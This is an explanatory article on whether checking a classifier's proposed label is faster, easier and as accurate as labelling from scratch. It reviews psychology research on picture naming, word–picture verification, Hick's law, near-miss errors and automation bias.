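# Judging Whether a Classifier's Label Is Correct, Compared with Labelling from Scratch: Speed, Mental Effort and Errors

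## Checking a label versus producing one

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items, such as photographs, e-mails, medical scans or job descriptions on census forms, into classes. There may be two classes or many thousands. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a tree is a maple, an oak or a baobab. Many classifiers compute a score for every class and output the highest-scoring class as the item's label. For a photograph of a dog, "dog" might score 0.8, with "wolf" and "cat" sharing most of the rest. The person who reviews the result often sees only the label, without the scores.

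Organisations employ people to review classifiers' labels because classifiers make mistakes. They usually assume that reviewing takes little effort, since the classifier has already chosen a label and the reviewer only has to accept or reject it.

### Why people review labels

Much of the reviewing happens while researchers are building the dataset from which a classifier will learn. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, wanted labels from 19,794 classes for about nine million photographs. They ruled out labelling by hand, partly because of the time and partly because nobody can learn and remember that many classes. Instead, they used image classifiers to propose labels, then asked people whether each proposed class was present in the photograph. They took the majority of seven answers from crowd workers, but with their own trained annotators they used only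 three answers for difficult classes (such as ginger beer) and one for easy classes.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used to compare image classifiers for over a decade, was built in a similar way, except that its proposed labels came from search engine queries. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how crowd workers saw the definition of one class with a set of candidate images, and checked whether each image contained an example of that class.

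People also review labels to measure how accurate a classifier is. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match a set of reference labels, so a wrong reference label counts against a classifier that got the image right. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use for testing, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, then used the new labels to examine the images that looked like the hardest in the test, those that all 66 classifiers had got "wrong", and found that 61% of them had been mislabelled. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had already had human experts review every remaining mistake of top models and sort the mistakes by type and severity.

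People can also review labels while the classifier is in use, before anybody acts on a mistake. EU law will soon make some of this review compulsory. Under the AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on what a machine proposes. If a remote biometric system identifies somebody, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before the operator acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026), the requirements for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III start to apply on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned.

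### Four tasks that go by the name of reviewing

A classifier might label a photograph of a dog correctly, as "dog", or give it one of three wrong labels. "Cat" and "wolf" are near-miss labels, each wrong but from a similar class, and "wolf" is the closer of the two. "Canoe" is an unrelated wrong label.

In verification, the person sees the photograph with one label and decides whether that label is correct, usually by answering yes or no. If the photograph shows a dog, they can reject "canoe" without identifying the animal, but to reject "wolf" they need to know how wolves differ from dogs, especially if the dog is a husky. A "no" rules out only the label shown, so the photograph still needs a correct one.

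Choosing from a list is a different task, and how different depends on the list. Given "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "canoe", a person can work by elimination, and seeing both "dog" and "wolf" suggests that the distinction matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proves that picking the right answer from a set of options is strictly easier than verifying a single answer. That result is about computation, though, and a very long list can still be hard for a person. Russakovsky and colleagues had trained annotators choose up to five labels per image from all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. The annotators averaged about one image a minute, and dog breeds could take several minutes. The challenge has no plain "dog" class, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, puts the number of dog breeds among the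 1,000 classes at 118, in addition to wolves, foxes and wild dogs. Untrained people's most common error was not considering the right class because they did not know it was an option.

Showing annotators a list of labels can change their answers as well as how long they take. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to judge a range of possible labels, one at a time, for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. This is partly because more than a fifth of the images contain objects from several classes. But annotators also often accepted many labels, up to ten, for images in which they perceived a single object. When the researchers showed a new group several labels together and asked them to choose one for the main object, the group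 as a whole chose far fewer labels. For example, someone who would accept "wolf" for a picture of a husky may well choose "dog" when shown both labels.

In free naming, a person sees the photograph without any labels and writes down what it shows. "Dog", "husky" and "puppy" are all acceptable, provided that somebody later maps these words onto the classifier's classes. The person naming the animal needs only one acceptable answer, whereas a person checking "Siberian husky" has to judge that particular answer, which may be close to the boundary between right and wrong. Producing an answer can therefore sometimes be easier than checking one, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* also acknowledges.

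Correction combines two of these jobs. The person first rejects the wrong label and then supplies the right one, by choosing or by naming. For *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, eight annotators saw each image with three suggested classes and confirmed or corrected its class. Having to supply the right label also affects whether people reject the wrong one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, taken from tables in company reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged an error. This requirement made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, presumably because accepting let them move on without the extra work.

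Choosing from the full list of classes and naming freely both count as labelling from scratch, because the person sees no proposed label. Working from a shortlist of a model's guesses falls between checking and labelling from scratch. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed raters up to eight candidate labels per image and asked for a yes, no or maybe on each, with "yes" and "no" only for cases where the rater was 95% sure. Volkov and colleagues showed annotators a model's top twenty guesses beside the image while they drew and named boxes. A claim about how much faster checking is than labelling means little without knowing which of these tasks were compared.

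### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A person who answers yes or no is doing a small classification task of their own, with two classes, "correct label" and "wrong label". The possible outcomes for the dog photograph fit in a two-by-two table:

| | The label is right ("dog") | The label is wrong ("cat", "wolf", "canoe") |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
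| **Checker rejects it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A missed error is a wrong label that the checker accepts, and a false rejection is a correct label that the checker rejects. Beck and colleagues call the corresponding mistakes undercorrection and overcorrection. The detection rate is the share of wrong labels that the checker rejects, so it is calculated using only the right-hand column.

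A false rejection wastes time because someone must relabel a photograph that was already labelled correctly, though they will probably choose "dog" again. A missed error stays in the dataset or is used in the decision, now with a person's approval.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show a checker's two error rates separately. Google's glossary gives the example of a model that predicts "no snow" every day in a place where snow falls on 25 days in a century. The model is right 99.93% of the time but misses every snowy day. By Guo's count, 11.1% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. Somebody who accepted 1,000 of them without looking would similarly be right about 889 times but have a detection rate of zero. The two error rates can also move in opposite directions. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed fewer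 targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common.

The table assumes that the reference labels are correct. That is fairly safe for dogs and canoes, but less so for ImageNet as a whole. Guo compared the relabelling by Volkov's group with the one by Beyer's group and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to Volkov's group and 15.7% according to Beyer's. Volkov and colleagues also report that when trained annotators took a second look at challenging images on which the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o model differed from theirs, they adopted the model's answer in about half the cases. Some "missed errors" in any study will therefore be disagreements about the reference labels.

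### Five premises behind the belief

There are good arguments that checking a label is easier than producing one. Psychologists have long distinguished recall from recognition, and *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on the same gap in language models, illustrates the difference with remembering a name versus picking it from a list. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues more generally that producing an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating a finished one does not.

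*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay on AI in university mathematics, argues that checking an answer is easier than producing one only where a bounded check exists, such as putting a solution back into its equation. Without one, the checker must be about as competent as someone who could have produced the answer, and often more so, because avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one. With image labels, almost anyone can reject a wrong "canoe" at a glance, but rejecting a wrong "wolf" takes the same knowledge of muzzles and coats as telling a wolf from a similar animal unaided.

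So "checking is easier" is too coarse to be true or false as it stands. It bundles together five claims:

1. A yes/no answer takes less time than a label. Answering "no" to "cat" is quicker than coming up with "dog" or finding it in a list.
2. Wrong labels are as easy to reject as right ones are to accept. "Cat", "wolf" and "canoe" give the checker no more trouble than "dog" would.
3. Checking takes less mental effort, that is, it imposes a lower cognitive load: the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. The load depends on the person as well as the task, and IEEE's *Cognitive load* entry has the example of a chess position that fills a novice's working memory and is a single familiar chunk to a master.
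4. The time saved does not come at the price of missed errors. Somebody who has seen the label "wolf" catches the mistake as reliably as a second person who labels the photograph without seeing it.
5. The saving survives the cost of relabelling whatever the checker rejects.

Any of these premises can hold while another fails. Suppose, for illustration, that accepting a right label takes one second, rejecting a wrong one takes four, and labelling from scratch takes three. If nine labels in ten are right, the average check takes 1.3 seconds. The first premise holds on average, but the second is false because rejecting a label takes longer than producing one. A manager who looks only at the average would miss this. Relabelling the rejected tenth adds 0.3 seconds per photograph, for a total of 1.6 seconds against three, so the fifth premise also holds. If the classifier is poor and six labels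 in ten are wrong, the average check takes 2.8 seconds, which is still slightly quicker than labelling. But relabelling adds 1.8 seconds per photograph, bringing the total to 4.6, so the team would save time by hiding the classifier's output and labelling everything from scratch.

The time a task takes doesn't always reflect the mental effort it requires. Scrolling to "dog" in a long alphabetical list is slow but takes hardly any thought, while deciding whether a husky has been wrongly labelled "wolf" might take two seconds of close attention. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that review can be almost as tedious as annotation itself, and that people avoid the effort whenever they can. Low effort may therefore mean that the task is easy, or that the checker has stopped doing it.

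Speed is ambiguous in the same way. A person who says yes to everything is fast, consistent and relaxed, and fails only the fourth premise. Real annotators are rarely that bad, but they are also biased towards confirming a proposed class. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) attributes this partly to annotators settling into a pace on clear cases, which outnumber ambiguous ones, and keeping that pace on photographs that need a longer look. Checking may therefore save some of its time by giving those photographs less attention than they need.

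## Why a yes-or-no answer can be faster than a name

The first premise is that people can reject the label "cat" for a picture of a dog faster than they can come up with "dog". Laboratory experiments support this for everyday objects. Psychologists have long timed people naming pictures, mainly to study speech, and some have also timed people deciding whether a word matches a picture.

### From a picture to a spoken word

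Johnson, Paivio and Clark (1996), in *Cognitive Components of Picture Naming*, describe three generally accepted stages: identifying the object, activating its name and generating the response. Indefrey and Levelt (2004), in *The spatial and temporal signatures of word production components*, split the process more finely and used 82 brain-imaging experiments to estimate when each step happens. Jodzio, Piai and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production*, give the estimates from this line of work for somebody who starts speaking 600 milliseconds (ms) after a picture appears:

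| Time after the picture appears | Step | For a picture of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 ms | Recognising the object | The person sees that it is a dog |
| 200–275 ms | Selecting a word | They settle on "dog" over "puppy" or "animal" |
| 275–355 ms | Retrieving the word's sounds | They recall the sounds of "dog" |
| 355–455 ms | Arranging the sounds into syllables | They assemble a single syllable |
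| 455–600 ms | Planning the mouth movements | They get ready to say it |

Recognising the dog takes only the first third of the time. Finding the word and preparing to say it take the other 400 ms.

Researchers disagree about how strictly the steps in naming follow one another. *Early Parallel Activation of Semantics and Phonology in Picture Naming* reports that a word's meaning and sounds become active in parallel. Carota, Schoffelen and colleagues (2022) examined the same question in *The Time Course of Language Production as Revealed by Pattern Classification*, recording 34 people as they named 134 images. The order matters little for a comparison with checking, because in any order a speaker has to settle on one word and prepare to say it, which a checker doesn't have to do.

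A naming time of 600 ms is fairly fast. Jodzio's participants practised on ten pictures at a time and then named each one six times. When people name each picture only once, averages of 800 to 900 ms are more typical. In Valente, Pinet and colleagues (2016), *“When” Does Picture Naming Take Longer Than Word Reading?*, 17 people named 120 line drawings and read the same 120 words aloud. They took 872 ms on average to start naming a drawing and 560 ms to start reading a word. Both tasks end with the same spoken word, so speaking can't account for most of the 312 ms difference. It probably comes from recognising the drawing and finding a name for it, which is harder when several names would fit.

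### What the checker can skip

In name–picture verification, the laboratory version of verification, a person reads a word such as "dog", which brings the concept of a dog to mind, and then sees a picture. They recognise the object, as they would when naming it, then compare it with the concept and press one key for a match or another for a mismatch. They don't have to find a word for the object, retrieve the word's sounds or prepare to speak.

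The most useful comparison of the two tasks comes from a study of hand gestures, *Individual Differences in Frequency and Saliency of Speech-Accompanying Gestures* (Chu, Meyer and colleagues, 2013). To measure how quickly each of 122 British English speakers could retrieve words, the researchers timed them on both naming and verification and subtracted one time from the other. In the verification task, participants saw a word such as "egg" for one second, a blank screen for a tenth of a second, and then a line drawing of either an egg or something else, such as a bicycle pump. The drawing matched the word in half of the 124 trials. The naming task used 62 other drawings, whose names were about as common, as short and as early learned as those in the verification task.

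Participants took 919 ms on average to start naming a drawing and 536 ms to verify one, a saving of 383 ms, or just over 40%. The saving varied widely between participants. One was 13 ms slower at verifying than at naming, while another was 880 ms faster. Naming and verification speeds were only weakly correlated (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so people who name drawings quickly don't necessarily verify them quickly.

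Participants also made fewer errors when verifying (7%) than when naming (19%), but this comparison overstates verification's advantage, because someone who has no idea what a drawing shows will still be right half the time when guessing between two keys, and almost never when guessing a name. If all the verification errors came from guesses, people were guessing on about 14% of trials, which is much closer to the error rate for naming.

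The time saving needs a similar adjustment, because timing started only when the drawing appeared, and participants had already had more than a second to read the word. Reviewers of a classifier's output often see the label and the photograph together, so reading the label counts towards their time. Valente's 560 ms for reading a word aloud is a rough guide to how much this might add, although part of it is spent preparing to speak, and people may be able to read the label and take in the photograph partly at the same time. The time limits also made verification look faster. Participants had four seconds to name a drawing but only 1.5 seconds to verify one, so the average left out the slowest checks. The 383 ms is therefore best treated as the saving for someone who already knows which label they are checking.

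### Does checking really bypass the word?

If people confirm a label by recognising the object, without retrieving its name, then properties of the word, such as how common it is, should have little effect on verification times. Properties of the object and its picture should still matter. An experiment with Spanish speakers found this pattern when people confirmed that a label matched. In a regression analysis, which estimates the separate contribution of each factor, visual and conceptual factors predicted response times, and word-related factors did not.

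Chu and Meyer (2010), in *Name-picture verification as a control measure for object naming*, only partly replicated this result. They repeated the experiment with British English speakers and found that word-related factors did affect "match" times, alongside the visual and conceptual ones. They also describe an older objection to using these times as a pure measure of recognition, which is that the printed name on a match trial may help the person recognise the picture. "Mismatch" times are no better as a measure, since visual and conceptual factors did not predict them in either experiment. Checking probably skips much of the work of finding a word, but the evidence is too mixed to say that it skips all of it.

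People also respond faster when they know the word in advance, even when they still have to say it. In *The Concise Language Paradigm (CLaP)* (Roos, Chauvet and Piai, 2024), 19 people heard a sentence with its last word missing and then named a picture of that word. They started speaking after 599 ms when the sentence gave the word away (as "the farmer milked the..." would for a cow), 768 ms when it gave little help, and 790 ms when they had heard only speech played backwards. When the picture was scrambled beyond recognition, they had to say the word "nothing", which took 693 ms, longer than naming an object they were expecting.

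Participants may have been this fast partly because they trusted the sentences. Those that made the word predictable were always followed by the expected picture, so a participant who had "cow" ready could start speaking after a cursory look. A reviewer whose classifier is nearly always right could similarly accept a label after a cursory look.

Seeing a label at the same moment as the picture helps less, and a wrong one can get in the way. Piai, Roelofs and colleagues (2014), in *Distinct Patterns of Brain Activity Characterise Lexical Activation and Competition*, asked 17 people to name drawings and ignore a word shown with each. People took 831 ms on average when the word was the object's own name (such as "dog" with a drawing of a dog), 894 ms when it was unrelated ("pin") and 911 ms when it came from the same category ("cat"). According to the same paper, naming a picture typically takes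 100 to 200 ms longer with a word present than without one, perhaps because the word slows the processing of the picture. This matters for correction, where the person has just read "cat" and has to come up with "dog", but the delay is small compared with the time it takes to find a class in a long list.

### The cost of having many classes

In these naming experiments, people answered from memory, without looking through a list of permitted names. Someone labelling from scratch for a classifier has to choose one of its classes, and the number of classes may affect how long that takes. The standard account of this effect is the Hick–Hyman law, based on experiments that the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman published in 1952 and 1953. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reviews the evidence for it.

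Hick's apparatus had ten lamps, each with its own key under one of the participant's fingers. When a lamp lit up, the participant pressed its key. The more lamps were in play, the longer the response took, but each extra lamp added less than the one before. For *n* equally likely alternatives, the law is usually written as

T = a + b × log₂(n)

where T is the response time, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The logarithm measures uncertainty in bits, and each doubling of the number of alternatives adds one bit. (Hick himself used n + 1, to allow for the possibility that no lamp lights up.) In Hick's task, b was about 200 ms per bit. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two months of practice reduced b from 73 to 23 ms. The part of the response time that depends on the number of classes then works out as follows:

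| Number of classes | Bits | Added time at 200 ms per bit | Added time at 23 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 1.0 | 0.20 s | 0.02 s |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.66 s | 0.08 s |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1.33 s | 0.15 s |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.99 s | 0.23 s |

Answering yes or no instead of choosing among 1,000 classes would save about 1.8 seconds per item at Hick's rate and about 0.2 seconds at the practised rate.

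The law also applies when the alternatives are not equally likely. It then replaces the logarithm with the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the alternatives, where p is the probability of each. If nine labels in ten are correct, a yes/no answer carries only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, which at Hick's rate takes 94 ms instead of 200. Checkers should therefore get faster, on average, as the classifier improves, simply because they can expect to say yes.

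The bottom rows of the table are unreliable. Liu and colleagues consider the law well supported only from about one to four bits (two to sixteen alternatives). Beyond that, it usually predicts times that are too long. They cite a textbook observation that reaction times seldom exceed one second, however many alternatives there are. However, one experiment on naming words found that times grew steadily up to about ten bits.

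The growth can also disappear when the response is natural or very well practised. In *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection*, Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) found that people named a digit no more slowly as the number of possible digits rose to eight, though they were faster when they knew the answer beforehand. In another experiment that Liu's group describes, participants with more than 75,000 trials of practice responded almost as quickly with 1,023 possible stimuli as with 31. Saying "dog" on seeing a dog is also very well practised, so knowing thousands of other nouns is unlikely to slow anyone down by seconds. For a small, fixed set of classes, each with its own key, an experienced annotator might lose very little time by labelling from scratch. At 23 ms per bit, choosing among ten classes takes only 53 ms longer than choosing between yes and no.

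A long class list is slow largely because people have to find the right entry, which is a different process from the one Hick measured. Reading a list from the top takes time in proportion to its length, so 1,000 classes take a hundred times as long as ten. Under the Hick–Hyman law, the added time would only triple. An alphabetical list is quicker because people can jump to roughly the right place, but only if they already know the name. Two seconds of choice time would be a small part of the minute or so that ImageNet's trained annotators spent on each image. They presumably spent the rest searching the list and working out what the photograph showed.

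### How fast a yes can be

A person verifying a label doesn't have to choose from a list, and a yes/no decision about a photograph can be very fast. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed participants photographs they had never seen, for 20 ms each, and asked them to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. Participants were right 94% of the time, with a median response time of 445 ms. Their brains' electrical activity began to differ between photographs with and without animals after about 150 ms.

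Later experiments looked for the shortest time people need to respond correctly. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity*, which summarises several of them, puts the earliest point at which correct responses reliably outnumber wrong ones at about 260 ms, including the time to decide and move. Eye movements are faster. In *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, people saw two photographs side by side and looked towards the one with an animal. Their median time was 181 ms, and they chose the correct side on 80.9% of trials. Some categories are evidently much easier to spot than others, since people looking for vehicles took 207 ms and were right only 63.2% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

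*A limit to the speed of processing in ultra rapid visual categorization* reports that three weeks of training on a set of photographs did not help people categorize them any faster than new ones. This is encouraging for annotation, because nearly every photograph a checker sees is new.

More specific questions take longer to answer. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, found that people took 40 to 65 ms longer to decide whether a photograph contained a dog or a bird than whether it contained an animal. Most errors were on photographs of other animals, and the extra time disappeared when the set included no other animals. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* also found that people answered faster and more accurately for broad categories than for specific ones. The time a yes/no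 answer takes depends on what the person has to tell apart, so labels that are nearly right take longer to reject.

These experiments differ from reviewing a classifier's labels in two ways that favour speed. Participants looked for the same thing in one photograph after another, as ImageNet's crowd workers did, whereas a classifier's label may change with every item. Participants in Thorpe's task also responded only when they saw an animal, so the 445 ms is the time for a yes, and the experiment did not measure how long a rejection takes.

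In nearly all of this research, the objects were easy to recognise. Chu's drawings showed things like eggs and flags, whose names people learn as small children, and Valente, Roos and Piai each showed participants the pictures and their names before the experiment. An annotator checking the label "Siberian husky" against a photograph of a similar breed may spend most of their time recognising the dog, which is the only step of naming that verification still requires.

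The way people answered also affects the size of the saving. Pressing a key takes almost no time, and naming is timed only until the person starts to speak. Real annotation adds time to both tasks for loading the image, looking around it and moving to the next one. If this adds two seconds to each task, Chu's saving of 383 ms falls from over 40% of the naming time to about 13%. But an annotator who labels from scratch usually has to type the label or find it in a menu, which takes much longer than starting to say "dog". In practice, a good part of the time saved by verification may come from avoiding typing and scrolling.

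## Rejecting a wrong label: a dog called a cat

To reject a label, a reviewer has to be sure that the photograph shows something else, which is harder when the label is close to the truth. In the most direct laboratory comparison, people rejected unrelated wrong labels, such as "canoe" for a dog, as quickly as they accepted right ones. They took about a tenth of a second longer to reject near-miss labels, such as "cat" for a dog, and wrongly accepted far more of them.

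### One drawing, three labels

*Interference during the retrieval of arithmetic and lexico-semantic knowledge* (Heidekum, Grabner and colleagues, 2019) reports a brain-imaging experiment with 46 students. While lying in a scanner, they saw line drawings of animals, insects, plants, fruits, tools and clothes, each with a German word, and pressed a button to say whether the word matched. Half the words were right. A quarter were wrong but came from the same category as the drawing ("cat" with a dog), and a quarter came from a different category ("cat" with a cup). The words in all three conditions were about equally long and equally common, so reading time should not explain any difference between conditions.

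The students also checked multiplications. Here a near miss was the answer to a neighbouring problem, as in 7 × 2 = 16, and an unrelated wrong answer was a number that does not appear in any multiplication table, as in 7 × 2 = 13.

| | Right answer | Near miss | Unrelated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with a drawing | 917 ms, 2% errors | 1,017 ms, 11% errors | 911 ms, 1% errors |
| Multiplication | 1,266 ms, 6% errors | 1,472 ms, 16% errors | 1,332 ms, 6% errors |

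With drawings, the 6 ms difference in time between accepting a correct word and rejecting an unrelated one was not statistically significant. Rejecting a near miss took 100 ms longer than accepting the correct word. Participants detected 99% of unrelated words and 89% of near misses.

The missed errors matter more than the lost time. Chu's participants saved 383 ms by verifying a drawing instead of naming it, so an extra 100 ms would still leave most of that saving. But a checker who misses 11% of similar wrong labels, such as "cat" for a dog, lets through eleven times as many as one who misses 1%. Not many of these misses can be due to ignorance, since the students knew what cats and dogs look like. Some may be due to hurry, because each drawing stayed on the screen for only 1.5 seconds, and people working at their own pace would probably do better.

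Heidekum and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between responses. "Cat" fits a drawing of a dog well enough to prompt a yes, which the person then has to suppress. Near misses also produced more activity than unrelated wrong answers in parts of the left frontal and parietal cortex, and two of these areas responded to both drawings and multiplications. Earlier studies had linked the same areas to selecting among competing memories and to demanding tasks in general. The similar result for multiplication suggests that the problem isn't limited to pictures and might also affect somebody checking job codes on a census form.

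There is less evidence for this effect in yes/no tasks than readers might infer from the numbers. The researchers knew of only one earlier study that had found it when people judged whether a word matched a picture. In most experiments with related words, people are asked to name the picture and ignore the word.

### The same test in people with aphasia

Researchers who study aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, use word–picture verification to find out what a patient can still understand. Durfee and Harnish (2022), in *Using word-picture verification to inform language impairment locus in chronic post-stroke aphasia*, describe a version in which a picture of a saw appears on separate occasions with "saw", "hammer" (related in meaning), "salt" (similar in sound) and "girl" (unrelated). A patient who accepts "hammer" but rejects "salt" and "girl" probably has trouble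 with meanings rather than sounds.

This version is also harder to pass by luck than a multiple-choice test. A person who guesses has a 25% chance of picking the right word from four, but only a 6.25% chance of answering yes or no correctly for all four words. Durfee and Harnish tested 16 people with aphasia, who made more errors of meaning when verifying words than when naming pictures. Part of this difference is to be expected because the verification test supplies a tempting wrong word, but a classifier also does this when it labels a dog "cat".

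Healthy people make few mistakes on such tests overall. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes a patient, Case AA, who judged 113 of 120 word–picture pairs correctly (94%), significantly worse than healthy controls. Five of his seven errors involved words related in meaning to the picture. A person can score well overall and still be weak on near misses. The Graz students were right on about 96% of all the drawings because three-quarters of the words they saw were either right or obviously wrong.

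### Is "no" slower than "yes" in itself?

People might take longer to say no than yes even when the label is nothing like the picture. Experiments can test this by using unrelated wrong words, so that similarity can't explain any delay.

In the preliminary experiment for *Can Prediction Error Explain Predictability Effects on the N1 during Picture-Word Verification?*, 35 people saw a picture of an object for two seconds and then, after a short delay, a word. The right words varied in how many people would choose them unprompted. In an earlier survey, everybody had called one picture a toothbrush, but only 21% had called a chocolate croissant a "pastry". People accepted a right word faster the more popular it was, but the time they took to reject a wrong word hardly depended on the picture's usual name. They therefore accepted right words faster than they rejected wrong ones when the right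 word was the obvious one, and about equally fast when it was an unusual choice. The main experiment, which made people wait before responding, found a similar but smaller effect.

*Processing of Synonyms and Homographs in Bilingual and Monolingual Speakers* (Martin, Pastureau and colleagues, 2024) found that Spanish speakers also took longer to accept a word for an object that had a second common name. An olive, for example, can be called either "oliva" or "aceituna".

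So how quickly a checker accepts a label depends on whether it is the word they already have in mind. This may be why the Graz students accepted right words no faster than they rejected unrelated ones. They saw the word and the drawing together, so they had no time to think of a name first. With multiplications, people may well recall the product before they judge the answer on the screen, and they accepted right answers 66 ms faster than they rejected even unrelated wrong ones.

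Class names therefore affect how quickly annotators can check labels. A checker looking at a photograph of a croissant will probably confirm "croissant" sooner than "pastry", even if both are correct. But there is little evidence that rejecting a label is much slower in itself. Most of the extra time in the drawing experiment arose because the wrong label resembled the right one.

### Similar classes slow matching more than naming

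Near misses would not affect the comparison between naming and checking if similar classes slowed both equally. Harvey and Schnur (2016), in *Different Loci of Semantic Interference in Picture Naming vs. Word-Picture Matching Tasks*, measured how similar items affected both kinds of task, using the same 64 pictures.

In the naming experiment, students named one picture at a time, in blocks that contained either a single category (bear, cat, lion, sheep) or a mixture (bear, car, shoe, chair). In the matching experiment, a different group of students read a word and then tapped the matching picture out of four, which came from either one category or several. Naming took 685 ms in the single-category blocks and 670 ms in the mixed ones, a difference of 15 ms. Matching took 676 ms when the pictures came from one category and 598 ms when they came from several, a difference of 79 ms when calculated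 before rounding.

The slowdown in naming appeared only after students had been through the same pictures more than once, and it was larger for less common words. The slowdown in matching was there from the first round and did not reliably depend on how common the word was. Harvey and Schnur conclude that similar items interfere with finding a word in naming, and with telling meanings apart in matching. If that is right, knowing the word "cat" very well won't help someone reject it as a label for a dog.

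The comparison is somewhat biased against matching. The students who matched saw all four animals at once, while those who named saw the other animals only on neighbouring trials. Choosing among four pictures is also a different task from answering yes or no. Still, the result suggests that similar classes reduce the time advantage of checking, because they slow checking more than naming.

According to Harvey and Schnur, earlier studies of both naming and matching found that, within a category, closely related items interfered more than distantly related ones. Heidekum's near misses only had to share a broad category with the drawing, such as tools or fruits, so "wolf" for a husky could well be harder to reject than the average near miss in that study.

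### Animal, dog, husky

Psychologists distinguish three levels at which people can categorise the same thing. A husky is an "animal" at the superordinate level, a "dog" at the basic level and a "husky" at the subordinate level. The basic level is the most general one at which members still share a common shape, and people use its words most readily. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people name objects and confirm their labels fastest at this level. But people categorise a penguin faster as a penguin than as a bird, and dog experts identify a breed as fast as they identify a dog.

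People spot an animal in a photograph slightly sooner than a bird or a dog when they don't have to process a new word each time. Macé and colleagues attribute the conflict with Rosch's results to the role of words. Tasks that involve reading or naming usually take 600 ms or more, and by then the visual system has already identified the finer category. People then respond faster to "dog" because it is the more familiar word for what they see. Checkers read labels, so they won't necessarily confirm "animal" faster than "dog".

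For a photograph of a dog, the label "cat" is harder to reject than "canoe" because people can tell roughly that the photograph shows an animal before they can tell which animal. That first impression is enough to rule out "canoe" but not "cat", so a checker who answers at that point will accept the wrong label.

The errors in Macé's experiment fit this account. Participants had to release a button whenever a photograph, flashed for 26 ms, contained a dog. They wrongly released it for 9.5% of the photographs without dogs, and 95% of these false alarms were for other animals. Since other animals made up half of the photographs without dogs, participants mistook about 18% of them for dogs, compared with about 1% of everything else. The mistakes were concentrated among foxes, wolves, bears and various kinds of cat. Participants released the button for 38.5% of the bears when they were looking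 for dogs, and for 6% when they were looking for birds. These rates are high because the photographs appeared so briefly, but the students in Graz, who had far more time, still failed to catch one near miss in nine.

Near misses also slow down the acceptance of correct labels. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers changed only the photographs that participants had to ignore. Participants took 391 ms on average to respond to a dog when none of these photographs showed an animal, 459 ms when half did, and 478 ms when all did. With other animals to rule out, they needed more detail before they could safely respond. A checker whose classifier often confuses dogs with wolves therefore has to look more closely at every photograph labelled "dog", even when the label is correct.

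Recordings of brain activity suggest that people distinguish between similar categories mainly when the task requires it. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, the brain's electrical responses to birds and to other animals were barely distinguishable when people were deciding whether a picture showed an animal. When they were deciding whether it showed a bird, the responses differed clearly from about 250 ms onwards. Someone who checks only whether a label looks roughly right may therefore never make the comparison needed to notice that it names a similar but wrong category.

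### A model of the decision

People take longer to reject near misses and wrongly accept them more often, and a single mechanism can produce both effects. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for fast two-way decisions, treats the decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for yes and one for no. Each moment of looking moves it toward one or the other, and the person responds when it reaches a boundary. If noise carries it to the wrong boundary first, the person makes an error.

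The basic version of the model has three main parameters. The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer. It is high when the label and the picture are easy to tell apart. The boundary separation, *a*, is the distance between the two boundaries, and it represents how much evidence the person demands before answering. The non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the picture and pressing the key. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

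error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(a × v))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − 2 × error rate)

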